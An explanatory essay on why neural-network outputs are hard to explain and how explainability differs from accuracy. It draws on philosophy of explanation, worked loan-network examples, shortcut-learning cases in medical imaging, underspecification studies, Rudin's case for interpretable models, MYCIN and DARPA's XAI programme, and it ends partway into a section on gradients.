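# Explaining the outputs of neural networks: how explainability differs from accuracy, and what philosophy says an explanation is

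## What is being asked when someone asks why a neural network gave an output?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic, using settings that an automatic procedure has fitted to examples. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a survey of the philosophical literature, lists diagnosing skin cancer and searching for planets around other stars among the uses of neural networks. Their answers are often right, but even a network's engineers cannot always explain why it produced a particular output, according to *XAI and philosophical work on explanation* (Knoks and Raleigh, 2022). A research field called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) has developed to deal with this problem. Philosophers of science have argued for generations about what an explanation is.

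A neural network's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are correct on a stated set of cases. Its explainability is whether anyone can answer why it gave an output, or why it behaves as it does. People disagree about what counts as an answer, partly because "why?" has several meanings here.

### From input to output

A network consists of artificial neurons in layers. A neuron, in this setting, is just a place in the calculation that holds a number, its activation. The input layer holds the data: the brightness of each pixel in a picture, say, or the entries on a form. Every later neuron gets its number in two steps. The program multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the neuron's bias. It then puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function f:

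activation = f(weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + … + bias)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The numbers in the last layer are the output, and the layers between the input and output layers are the hidden layers. The teaching example in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) has only 13 neurons but needs 42 weights and 10 biases. Networks in industrial use can have millions of neurons.

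Here is a smaller one, which a lender might use to decide on loans. The weights are invented. The inputs are an applicant's income x1 and debt x2, both in tens of thousands of euros, and there are two hidden neurons:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − 3)
- score = h1 − 2·h2

The lender approves a loan at a score of 1 or more. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and debts of €35,000 has x1 = 4 and x2 = 3.5. That makes h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.5, so the score is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the lender refuses.

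Both hidden neurons are easy to interpret because someone chose the weights with a purpose in mind. h1 is the amount by which income exceeds debt, and h2 is the part of the debt above €30,000. The non-linear step sets negative values to zero. Without these cut-offs, the score would be x1 − 3·x2 + 6 for everybody, and extra layers would not help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With them, as long as income still exceeds debt, a further €10,000 of debt takes one point off the score of an applicant with little debt and three points off the score of someone already past €30,000.

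### How training sets the weights

In a real network, a program sets the weights. The designers choose the number and size of the layers, and the program starts with random weights. It then uses training data, which for a lender would be past applications, each labelled with the right answer. As Donner and colleagues describe the procedure, the program runs the inputs through the network, compares the outputs with the labels and computes an error, such as the average squared difference. For each weight, it uses calculus to find the rate at which the error would change if only that weight moved slightly. It then shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process, which is called gradient descent.

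One step is easy to follow by hand. Suppose the refused applicant turned up in the lender's records as somebody who had repaid an earlier loan, with a target score of 1. The squared error is (−0.5 − 1)² = 2.25. Each of the two output weights multiplies an activation of 0.5, so for each of them the rate of change is 2 × (−1.5) × 0.5 = −1.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on h1 rises from 1 to 1.15 and the weight on h2 from −2 to −1.85. The score moves to −0.35 and the squared error falls to about 1.82. An actual training run adjusts all the weights and repeats this a great many times on different examples. The figure of −1.85 is nobody's judgement about debt; it came out of one record, a step size and whatever values the weights had before. (The step is only an illustration, and the loan network keeps its original weights.)

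Beisbart and Räz point out that the creators of an older, rule-based program fully determine its predictions, whereas in machine learning they specify only how the program learns to predict. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that "neural networks aren't built; they're grown," so researchers typically do not know how their models perform a given task and have to find out by observation and conjecture, much as natural scientists do.

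After training, developers test a network's accuracy on data they kept out of training. They do this because a network can reach zero error on its training examples and may still do worse on new cases, a fault known as overfitting. If a network sorts pictures into dogs, bears and humans, getting a third of the held-out pictures right is no better than guessing, but getting nine out of ten right is pretty good evidence that it has learned something. To measure accuracy, a tester needs the outputs and the right answers, but doesn't need to know how the network calculated those outputs.

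### Five questions behind one "why?"

Hempel and Oppenheim's classic paper, *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), divides an explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the sentence describing what needs explaining, and the explanans is the set of sentences offered to account for it. In one of their examples, a mercury thermometer is placed in hot water, and its column drops for a moment and then shoots up. The sentence describing this is the explanandum. The explanans contains facts about the case (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, in hot water) and general laws about heat and expansion. The glass warms and widens first, which makes room for the mercury, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did.

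XAI researchers have borrowed both words and use them more loosely. In *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate XAI methods, the explanandum is a model or one of its decisions, and the explanans is whatever the XAI method produces. If a network has labelled a photograph, the explanans may be a heatmap marking the parts of the picture that most influenced the label. A heatmap is not a sentence, though, and is neither true nor false until someone reads a claim into it. Dembinsky and colleagues call that step interpretation.

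On either usage, one first has to settle what is being explained. If explanations are answers to why-questions, as *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) holds, then one can ask at least five such questions about a neural network, and Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, was right to call the public demand for explanation ambiguous.

The refused applicant presumably wants to know why *this* application failed. The answer is a local explanation, one that concerns a single output. For example, the application might have failed because the applicant's income exceeds their debt by only €5,000, and €5,000 of that debt is above the €30,000 mark, where it counts extra against them.

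An auditor may want to know how the network treats applicants in general, which calls for a global explanation, one that covers all of the model's behaviour. The loan network has a short and complete one. Up to €30,000 of debt, income must exceed debt by at least €10,000, and each additional €1,000 of debt above €30,000 requires an additional €3,000 of income. This rule can be applied to any single case, so an applicant with debts of €35,000 needs an income of €55,000. But the whole rule can't be worked out from a single case. An applicant with €20,000 of income and €15,000 of debt scores 0.5 and is also refused, but the €30,000 mark has nothing to do with that refusal.

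*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) writes a local explanation as e(f(x)) and a global one as e(f), where f is the model and x is an input. For large networks, *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that an explanation made for one data point may not hold beyond it. Hempel and Oppenheim had drawn a similar distinction in physics, between asking why an oar looks bent in water and asking why light obeys the law of refraction.

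If the network had been trained, asking why it puts such a heavy weight on debt above €30,000 would be a question about its history: the records, the random starting values and the settings of the training run. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) treats the learning phase and the operation of the trained model as separate things that may need explaining. The history can be hard to use even when it is fully recorded. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) remarks that nobody can conclusively infer the trained weights from the training settings alone, although anyone with the data and enough computing power can rerun the training and get them. Statisticians have also long known that models with quite different internal workings can predict about equally well from the same data, so pointing to the records does not explain why training produced this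 model rather than another.

A developer might be more interested in why the network is accurate. That explanation has to include facts about borrowers. If people with debts above €30,000 do in fact default more often, that is part of why the network does well, and it would be true whatever the network's weights were. Researchers have also tried to explain why deep networks (those with many layers) in general do well on new cases. Beisbart and Räz mention a proposal by Tishby and co-workers, from 2015 and 2017, which appeals to a trade-off between accurate prediction and a compressed representation of the input. Even if that proposal is correct, it doesn't explain why the network gave the applicant a particular output.

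Another question is why heavily indebted people default. An accurate network may predict that they will, but one can understand the network without learning what causes defaults. Knoks and Raleigh warn that papers on XAI often discuss both whether something explains the network and whether the network explains the world, and that the word "model" adds to the confusion. It sometimes means the network, which is a model of the world, and sometimes a simplified model of the network. Beisbart reports in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) that it is still controversial whether opaque networks give any understanding of real-world phenomena.

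### "Explainable", "interpretable", "understandable"

The field's vocabulary does not separate these questions. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a survey, researchers usually use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. Some reserve "interpretable" for models whose procedure a person can follow directly from the parameters, and call a model "explainable" if it remains a black box and needs a separate method to help explain it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, whose view Beisbart and Räz discuss, instead hold that a network's outputs already have explanations (one can describe the network as a web of causes, for example) and that interpretation means making such an explanation understandable. Beisbart and Räz find this rather stipulative, because computer scientists who work on interpretability do not seem to already have an explanation that they merely want to interpret. This looks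 like a fair objection.

Here "explainability" keeps the wide sense given at the start and covers all five questions. "Interpretable" describes an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough in form that a person can follow how it computes its outputs. The one exception is "mechanistic interpretability", the name of research on the internal parts that produce a network's behaviour. "Understanding" means a person's grasp of an explanation.

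### Why seeing the weights is not enough

Writers on the subject call a network opaque, or a black box. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. Opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time. The loan network is opaque to an applicant who has only the refusal letter, but it stops being opaque to him with respect to the refusal when he sees the three formulas.

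For a large network the weights do not have that effect. The calculation is too long, for a start. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which no human can check step by step, and Beisbart and Räz extend the point to deep networks, both for the computations in training and for those that lead from one input to one output. Some arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. A person who did one multiplication per second without a break would need more than eleven days to use each of a million weights once, and almost 32 years for a billion. (Not all machine learning is like this. A small decision tree, which sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow.)

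Even someone with the patience to read every step would find only multiplications and additions of unlabelled numbers. In the loan network, h1 means "income left over after debt" because somebody designed it that way. Training attaches no such descriptions, and Beisbart and Räz write that researchers who know all the parameters still cannot easily match the activity of the neurons to features that people recognise in the data. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on the same difficulty. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and it is unclear how anyone would find the turbulence or the temperature in it. Whether a complete record of the steps could still count as an explanation depends on one's theory of explanation.

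Humphreys also left open which elements are relevant, since that varies with the kind of process. With neural networks, it varies with the question as well. A person who has the three formulas knows everything relevant to why the applicant got a score of −0.5. If the network had come from training, that person would still need information that a file of weights doesn't contain. Explaining how the network got those weights would require the training records and starting values, and explaining its accuracy would require facts about who repays.

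## Why does a correct output leave the question open?

Suppose two networks, A and B, each answer 95 out of the same 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If they get the same five wrong, they agree on everything. If their errors do not overlap, they give opposite answers to ten questions. With only two possible answers, they differ exactly where one network is right and the other is wrong, so

disagreements = errors of A + errors of B − 2 × shared errors

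Two networks that each make five errors on the same 100 loan applications are both 95% accurate, but they can disagree about any even number of applications from 0 to 10. Their accuracy also doesn't show how they reach the answers they share. Network A may approve a loan because the applicant has little debt, while network B approves the same loan because of the applicant's postcode.

Accuracy is measured over a set of cases, whereas a local explanation concerns one output and can be available whether that output is right or wrong. In one version of the loan example, the small network mistakenly refused an applicant who had repaid an earlier loan, and anyone with the three formulas can explain that mistake exactly. A highly accurate model can also have an explanation that makes it look useless. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if only 2% of patients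 have a disease, a model that rarely detects it will nearly always be right. A program that answers "no" for every patient would be 98% accurate, even though its outputs depend on nothing about the patient. A large network with random weights, by contrast, is both inaccurate and hard to follow.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly argues that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a medical model to keep working on data from a new setting. A developer might build a model that does by using larger and more varied training data, without understanding the model, though Grote doubts that this would be enough by itself in medicine, where datasets are small.

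### The barometer and the storm

Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. On their account, one explains an event by deriving a description of it from laws and particular facts, and the same derivation would have been a prediction if someone had produced it before the event.

The standard counterexample is a barometer. Suppose a storm always follows a sharp fall in the reading. We can then derive a good forecast of a storm from that regularity and today's reading. But the reading does not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Forcing the needle down or jamming it in place would not change whether a storm comes.

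Hempel later split the thesis in two. He continued to defend the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he granted that the converse, which the barometer counts against, was open to question. The philosopher Michael Scriven challenged the claim Hempel kept, using the example of paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, though most of them never develop it. Syphilis seems to explain why a patient has paresis, although nobody could have predicted the paresis from the syphilis. Hempel answered that the syphilis is only part of an explanation.

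The surviving half is useful for neural networks. A trained network of the kind described so far always gives the same output for the same input, so a failed prediction can't be blamed on chance. An account of an output is at best incomplete if it doesn't let us work out what the output would have been for a different input. For example, someone who claims that a refusal depended on the part of the debt above €30,000 should be able to work out the score with debts of €25,000. For the applicant with €40,000 of income, it would have been 1.5, an approval.

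Passing that sort of test by correlation alone is not enough, though. A second network trained on the same records might match the first one's outputs nearly every time. It would predict them well but not explain them, just as the barometer predicts the storm without explaining it.

### Shortcuts in medical records and X-rays

A barometer works in every town because air pressure drives both the needle and the weather, but a network may pick up a correlation that holds only where its training data came from. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is unreliable where people will use the network.

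The best-known medical case comes from a project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell it, neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method based on a weighted sum of the features. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5.)

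The project also trained a model made of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, they would have been in much greater danger. The project's members reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern from the same records. They could have repaired that fault, for example by removing the asthma feature, but they worried that the networks might have similar faults they could not see. They therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could find that weight and change it.

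Held-out data would not have exposed the fault. The test patients had received the same kind of care, so the asthmatics among them also survived more often, and a model scored better for rating them as low-risk. The model correctly predicted who would die given the treatment they were likely to get, but the hospital needed to know who would die if sent home.

The evidence about the neural networks is indirect, because nobody looked inside them. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to records of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. It showed the asthma pattern again, and it also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as less likely to die. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. A later talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, states the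 belief that the networks of the 1990s had also learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time, because the rule-based model happened to contain no rules about them. If the networks did learn these patterns, the project was right to be cautious.

Many groups had reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks and tested directly what they relied on. For their first dataset, they followed the common practice of taking positive and negative images from different sources. The negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital, and the positive ones came from a collection of 408 images from scientific publications and websites. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore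 perfectly predicted the right answer.

The network did well on held-out images from the same collections, but it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked some less damaging explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, so excess complexity was not the cause. Counting as positive only the images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not help either.

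They then computed heatmaps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the edges of the image and the small markers that show the patient's left or right side. The two collections used different styles of marker. A heatmap is only suggestive, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplied the odds by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divided the odds by roughly 280. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. By the reported p-values, no more than four of those had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also pushed the output towards COVID-19.

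These are single images, so the exact factors may not be typical. But the swaps are interventions, so they show that the output depended on the marker, which we could not have learned from the accuracy figure.

DeGrave and colleagues found that testing a network at a different hospital helps less than one would hope, because the difference in shoulder position was also present in the Spanish data. A network that used this difference would keep some of its accuracy there for the same bad reason. They concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease.

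Vandenburgh compares such cases to reading the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. But someone who trusts clocks has a good method and the bad luck to consult a stopped one, whereas the X-ray network's method itself depends on luck. The comparison is also a bit unfair, because the network seems to have used some genuine signs of disease too. Vandenburgh allows that training for accuracy alone may sometimes lead a network to the right features.

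Later work suggests that the data caused much of the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks, each built to detect one kind of shortcut. They found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. The result for the curated collections is encouraging, though it does not rule out other shortcuts, such as posture. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still named shortcut learning as a major reason why the first year of the pandemic had produced so few clinically usable X-ray models, and added that more data does not necessarily fix it.

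### The same training, a different network

Even with cleaner data, correct outputs would not fully reveal how a network computes them, as the loan network can show. Suppose nobody in the lender's records owes more than €30,000. The second hidden neuron, h2, is then 0 for every past applicant. In the training procedure described earlier, the adjustment to the output weight on h2 is proportional to h2, so that weight stays at its random starting value. One training run might leave it at −2 and another at +2. The two networks would give identical scores to every applicant in the training and test data.

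The two networks disagree about the applicant with €40,000 of income and €35,000 of debt. The network with the weight of −2 gives him −0.5 and refuses him, while the network with +2 gives him 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 and approves him. The records contain no mistakes and no shortcut here, but they do not determine what the network should do with large debts.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. To look for this, they trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They confirmed that the resulting networks were equally accurate on ordinary test data, then tried them on harder or unusual cases.

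One experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. Yet a typical pair gave different labels to 16.0% of the pictures, so the label a user got for those pictures depended on which copy they had. The pair would have disagreed on about 48% if their errors had not overlapped at all, so they had at least two thirds of their errors in common. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the standard deviation in accuracy rose to 2.4 points, and ordinary test accuracy did little to predict which copies would be most accurate.

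D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on a much larger set of images, and it did better. Its copies reached 86.2% accuracy and disagreed on only 6.4% of the ImageNet pictures, but they disagreed on 25.3% of photographs of objects in unfamiliar settings.

Models with the same design, the same data and nearly the same accuracy can differ a good deal in how much their answers depend on a stereotype. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, from scratch five times, then adapted each version 20 times to decide which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers gave them sentences in which the wording settles who "he" or "she" is, and measured how far the models instead favoured matches between gender and profession. Across the models, the correlation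 between that tendency and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and it had almost no relation to accuracy.

Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. They performed similarly on images from the types of camera used in training, but their performance varied more on images from a type not used in training. A comparable test with skin images gave weaker evidence. Performance varied more for some skin types, but sampling noise could account for most of that variation.

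In the pneumonia case, the asthma pattern in the hospital records improves predictions, so any sufficiently accurate model is likely to learn it, and removing it would lower the measured accuracy. In the BERT experiment, however, relying on stereotypes barely improved accuracy, so a developer who looked for copies that relied on them less could have chosen one with almost no loss of accuracy. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) suggests measuring how many distinct models one can train for a task, as an indication of how far the data are from determining a unique solution and how much trust a model deserves.

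All these networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems. But the reason held-out tests missed the differences applies to newer models too, whatever their size. Test cases drawn from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish two models that differ only on other cases.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. She criticises a chart that the American defence research agency DARPA included in its 2016 call for XAI proposals, which showed more accurate types of model as less explainable. She objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as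 age, income or number of previous arrests. On such data, she writes, neural networks often do no better than much simpler models.

She has a technical argument for why this might be so. Take all the models of some type and pick the one with the smallest error, f*. Then collect every model that is nearly as good:

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the set of models under consideration, L(f) is the error (or loss) of model f, and ε is the small amount of extra error we accept. R, called the Rashomon set, contains the models in F whose error is within ε of the lowest. Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" into statistics, after Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Finite data usually leave room for many models with nearly equal error. Rudin argues that if R is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a person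 can understand.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a proof that, under weak assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. It also gives a rule of thumb that the set is probably large if very different learning methods perform about equally well on the same data. The results of Caruana and colleagues can be used to test this rule. They compared five methods on the pneumonia records and on a much larger dataset about hospital readmission within 30 days. Their GA2M adds up the values of a separate curve for each feature and a limited number of terms for pairs of features. A GAM leaves out the pairs. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

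| Method | Readable? | AUC, readmission | AUC, pneumonia deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LogitBoost | no | 0.7835 | 0.8493 |
| GA2M | yes | 0.7833 | 0.8576 |
| GAM | yes | 0.7795 | 0.8542 |
| Random forests | no | 0.7671 | 0.8460 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.7523 | 0.8432 |

The scores differ by less than 0.015 for pneumonia and just over 0.03 for readmission. A readable model comes first in one column and misses first place by 0.0002 in the other. The table doesn't include a neural network. In the 1990s, neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M. But on the project's other dataset, neural networks had beaten logistic regression by 0.09, so a developer whose only readable option was logistic regression would have faced a trade-off between accuracy and readability. By 2015, better readable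 models had become available.

One can question how readable these models are. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, each with its own graph or heatmap. A doctor can see what asthma contributes to a patient's score and correct it, which is a big improvement on a neural network. But Rudin herself mentions that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and by that standard nobody can take in all 56 graphs together.

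Rudin's most striking example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a much smaller model, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false alarms. This is a good argument against paying for a secret formula, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks because, as Rudin says, experts designed COMPAS by hand. Its documentation also suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. However, she also cites other studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest no better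 than interpretable ones.

In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for a black box that predicts loan defaults, plus an explanation of it. Rudin was part of a team that entered an interpretable model instead and won a recognition prize. She reports that the two approaches performed equally well on those data. In her project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data, then fixing them, so interpretability raised accuracy in that case. These are Rudin's accounts of her own projects. They involve credit, crime and maintenance records, the kind of data her claim is about, so they don't tell us much about photographs or text.

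Even on her home ground, there is an exchange rate somewhere. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, it removes a rule if doing so adds no more than one percentage point of training error. A shorter list can therefore fit the training data worse, but it won't necessarily do worse on new cases, because a longer list may be overfitted. If some short list is nearly as good as the best model of any kind, restricting the search to short lists loses almost no accuracy and may even improve it. If there is no such list, the restriction reduces accuracy, and collecting more data of the same kind will not fix that. Whether a trade-off exists therefore depends on the task, and finding out requires trying to build the simple model. That takes expertise and often a lot of computing, since finding the best rule list is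 a hard problem in general, although CORELS needed less than a minute for the Florida data. Rudin has proposed that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which seems a sensible minimum.

### When the input is a photograph

A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels is not a promising way to recognise a bird. Rudin agrees that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition. DeGrave and colleagues had the same problem with pixels when they wanted a simple model to compare with their X-ray network. Because the pixels had no stable meaning from one X-ray to the next, they fitted a logistic regression to 1,024 features that a deep network had computed from the image, so only the last step of the model was simple.

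For images, Rudin proposes a neural network with an interpretable part. During training, the network learns prototypes, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It classifies a new photograph by scoring how similar parts of the photograph are to the prototypes and taking a weighted sum of the scores. The heatmaps and prototypes it displays are part of the actual computation. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a user can see that two throats were matched without learning what the similarity score is based on.

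Grote separates this moderate kind of interpretability from the strong kind, in which the entire model has a simple form. He thinks the strong kind may not be feasible in clinical medicine and that the moderate kind has better prospects. That seems right for images. If so, where deep networks have the greatest advantage, models can be only partly interpretable without losing accuracy, since a person can follow the last step of a prototype network but not all of it.

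*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that researchers can now compute Rashomon sets for some kinds of model and search them for the fairest or most readable member, so there is often no excuse for using a black box in high-stakes decisions. The argument is strong for tabular data, but for photographs, no one has shown that the set of good models contains any simple ones.

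Rudin welcomes the same multiplicity that worried D'Amour and colleagues. *Can we Agree?* (2023) notes that near-optimal models trained on the same task may base their predictions on different features. Someone choosing a model can therefore insist on a readable one, or on one that ignores gender, often without losing accuracy. This is less helpful for explaining an output that someone has already received. A lender who replaces a neural network with an equally accurate list of rules can explain every refusal from then on, but the rules may not explain last year's refusals, because the network may have turned those people down for other reasons.

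## How does explainable AI research turn the demand into methods?

Most XAI methods are meant for cases like last year's refusals, where the lender has to explain the network it used, however hard that network is to read. They are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure explains a finished model. The demand for explanations is older than these methods, and researchers first tried to meet it in programs whose rules people had written.

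### Programs that printed their rules

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose a drug. It applied if-then rules that its developers had obtained from medical experts. As Scott, Clancey and colleagues explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, the developers built every rule from 60 standard components. Each component had an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a readable sentence, which it printed to explain a step that used the rule.

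In one sample consultation, the doctor saw a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY showed the rule that used the answer. The organism's stain, shape and oxygen needs were already known, and if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is definite) that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again showed the next rule, which used the family to identify the organism. Typing HOW and the number of a statement showed the basis for that statement, either another rule or one of the doctor's earlier answers.

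This was an accurate account of the program's steps, but it could leave out the medical reasons behind them. Clancey discovered this when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students, as he recounts in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could print the rule, but it contained nothing about the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. It also couldn't give a medical reason for considering one hypothesis before another, because that often depended on the order in which someone had entered the rules. Clancey adds that doctors often can't explain why the rules they follow are correct either.

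A trained neural network has no rules to print. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) suggests that explaining such a model can be seen as finding a more readable model that approximates it, though this describes only some current methods.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA drew up its XAI programme in 2015, and four years of research began in 2017, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). The agency defines an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). The intended user is someone like an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to follow up a program's recommendation. Such a user might ask why the program did not recommend something else, when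 it fails, or how to correct an error.

The programme had eleven teams building systems and one studying the psychology of explanation. DARPA envisaged three strategies. A team could alter a deep network so that it learned more explainable features, or use a type of model that was interpretable to begin with. It could also leave the black box alone and experiment on it from outside until it could infer an approximate model of its behaviour. (The chart of accuracy against explainability that Rudin objected to appears in this article too, and Gunning and Aha call it "notional".)

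DARPA's definition is mostly about the effect on the user, so it can be tested by checking whether people who have seen the explanations can predict what the system will do next. It leaves open whether an explanation that gives people the right expectations must also be true.

### One word for several goals

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant or why anyone should want it. He found that people typically ask for interpretability when the score that training improves does not match what they want from the model in use. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly trace the need to problems that nobody has fully specified. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or write down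 everything that "fair" should mean for a loan. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this from uncertainty that can be quantified, such as the likely error in an estimate of a missile's position.

Researchers now list trust, debugging, fairness, recourse and scientific insight as goals of XAI. An explanation that serves one of these goals can be useless for another.

Lipton points out that if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. But we may also care *which* cases a model gets right. If it tends to fail only where people also fail, we wouldn't expect worse results from handing over the decision, but if it fails on cases that people find easy, someone should keep supervising it. To tell which is true, we need to know the pattern of the model's errors, which an explanation of a single refusal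 doesn't show.

A developer who is debugging wants even the detail that would overwhelm a customer. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's overview of the DARPA programme, describes a technique that compares the evidence behind a network's decision about a picture with the evidence it acquired in training, and corrects some of the network's initial answers. This raised accuracy on a set of bird pictures from 82.3% to 85.0%, but an explanation of that kind would be of no use to a refused loan applicant.

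Checking a model for fairness usually requires a global explanation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest for detecting bias, because one has to compare how the model treats different groups. Local explanations can be misleading, as in Lipton's example of university admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership" that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

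Recourse is a way for the applicant to get a different decision next time, so the explanation has to mention something he can change. This can conflict with the lender's interests. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to American credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. They are no better able to repay, and if enough of them do it, the score becomes a worse predictor of repayment.

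Scientific insight can be about the network or about the world. Nguyen (2026), writing about the network in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, lists explainability, reproducibility and predictability as conditions for scientific understanding of AI, and argues that progress in deep learning still comes more from large experiments than from explanatory theory. Researchers who want to learn about the world have a further problem, which even a completely readable model doesn't solve. Lipton shows how fragile the weights in a weighted sum are with the example of a model that predicts flu. Its weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

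### Gradients

Training uses the rate at which the error changes with each weight. One can also hold the weights fixed and ask how fast the output changes with each input. These rates make up the gradient:

gradient of f at x = (∂f/∂x1, ∂f/∂x2, …, ∂f/∂xn)

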